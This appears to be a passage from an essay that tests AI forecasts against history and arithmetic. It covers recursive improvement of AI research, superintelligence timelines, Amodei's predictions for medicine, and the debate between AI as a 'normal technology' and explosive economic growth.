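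Progress could also keep getting faster. In a simple model, each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the quality of AI software *r* times, and better software does proportionally more research on the same chips. Each doubling of quality then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(1 − 1/*r*). If *r* is 1.5, the rate rises by 26% each time, so every doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower *r*.

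Lifland and colleagues cite a similar model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if the feedback is strong enough. Their simpler extrapolations, several of which assume no further acceleration, still put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But in August their own main model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's study, so that model is weak support for a precise new date.

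Kurzweil's record is a reason for caution about current AI forecasts that expect progress to feed on itself. He argued the same thing, and that assumption made his forecasts for chips and lifespans too early. Unlike Kurzweil, who mostly assumed an acceleration, METR has measured one, but it has lasted only about a year, at one company, on tasks that are easy to score.

### Decades of medicine in five to ten years

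In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. That period starts when such AI arrives, so the forecast isn't due yet. He listed the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan among the possible results.

His forecast implies progress between 5 and 20 times as fast as usual. A new drug takes a median of 36 years from the start of the underlying research to approval, including about eight years of clinical trials. If AI made the other 28 years of work ten times as fast, the total would be 2.8 + 8, or about 11 years, which is only 3.3 times as fast as usual. A fivefold speedup would require finishing in 7.2 years, which leaves 4.4 years for trials if the other work still takes 2.8. A 20-fold speedup would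 require finishing in 1.8 years, which is too short to show that a treatment for ageing lasts.

Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, and that trials can quickly show when a treatment is very effective, as they did for the COVID-19 vaccines. AI could also choose better drugs to test. If 24% of the drugs entering trials won approval instead of 8%, patients would get three times as many new drugs even if trials took just as long. His case is therefore strongest for diseases where doctors can see a benefit within months, and weakest for extending lifespan.

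Researchers expect AI to help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that nearly all of 250 respondents thought AI would bring forward an important discovery that would otherwise take ten years. The survey measured only expectations, and forecasters in 2005 also expected a lot from medicine.

### A normal technology or faster growth

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people adopting those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and work around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are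 dangerous, and argue that tests of ability measure little of the messy parts of a job. The record of adoption forecasts supports them, as does the lack of a large effect on economic output so far. Their argument is weakest on speed, since the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026).

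Davidson argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could speed up economic growth. In many economic models, growth comes from new ideas, which people produce. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can replace researchers and other workers, extra output can pay for more AI to do their work, and growth could reach 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The rapid progress in mathematics supports the first step, that AI can produce ideas. The weak point is that output may depend on things AI can't speed up, such as clinical trials, construction or regulatory approval.

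The two views disagree more about AI's effects than about what it can do. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how society would be affected if AI research sped up. Forecasts from 2005 to 2015 can't settle that question, because none of the technologies in them could do the research needed to improve itself.
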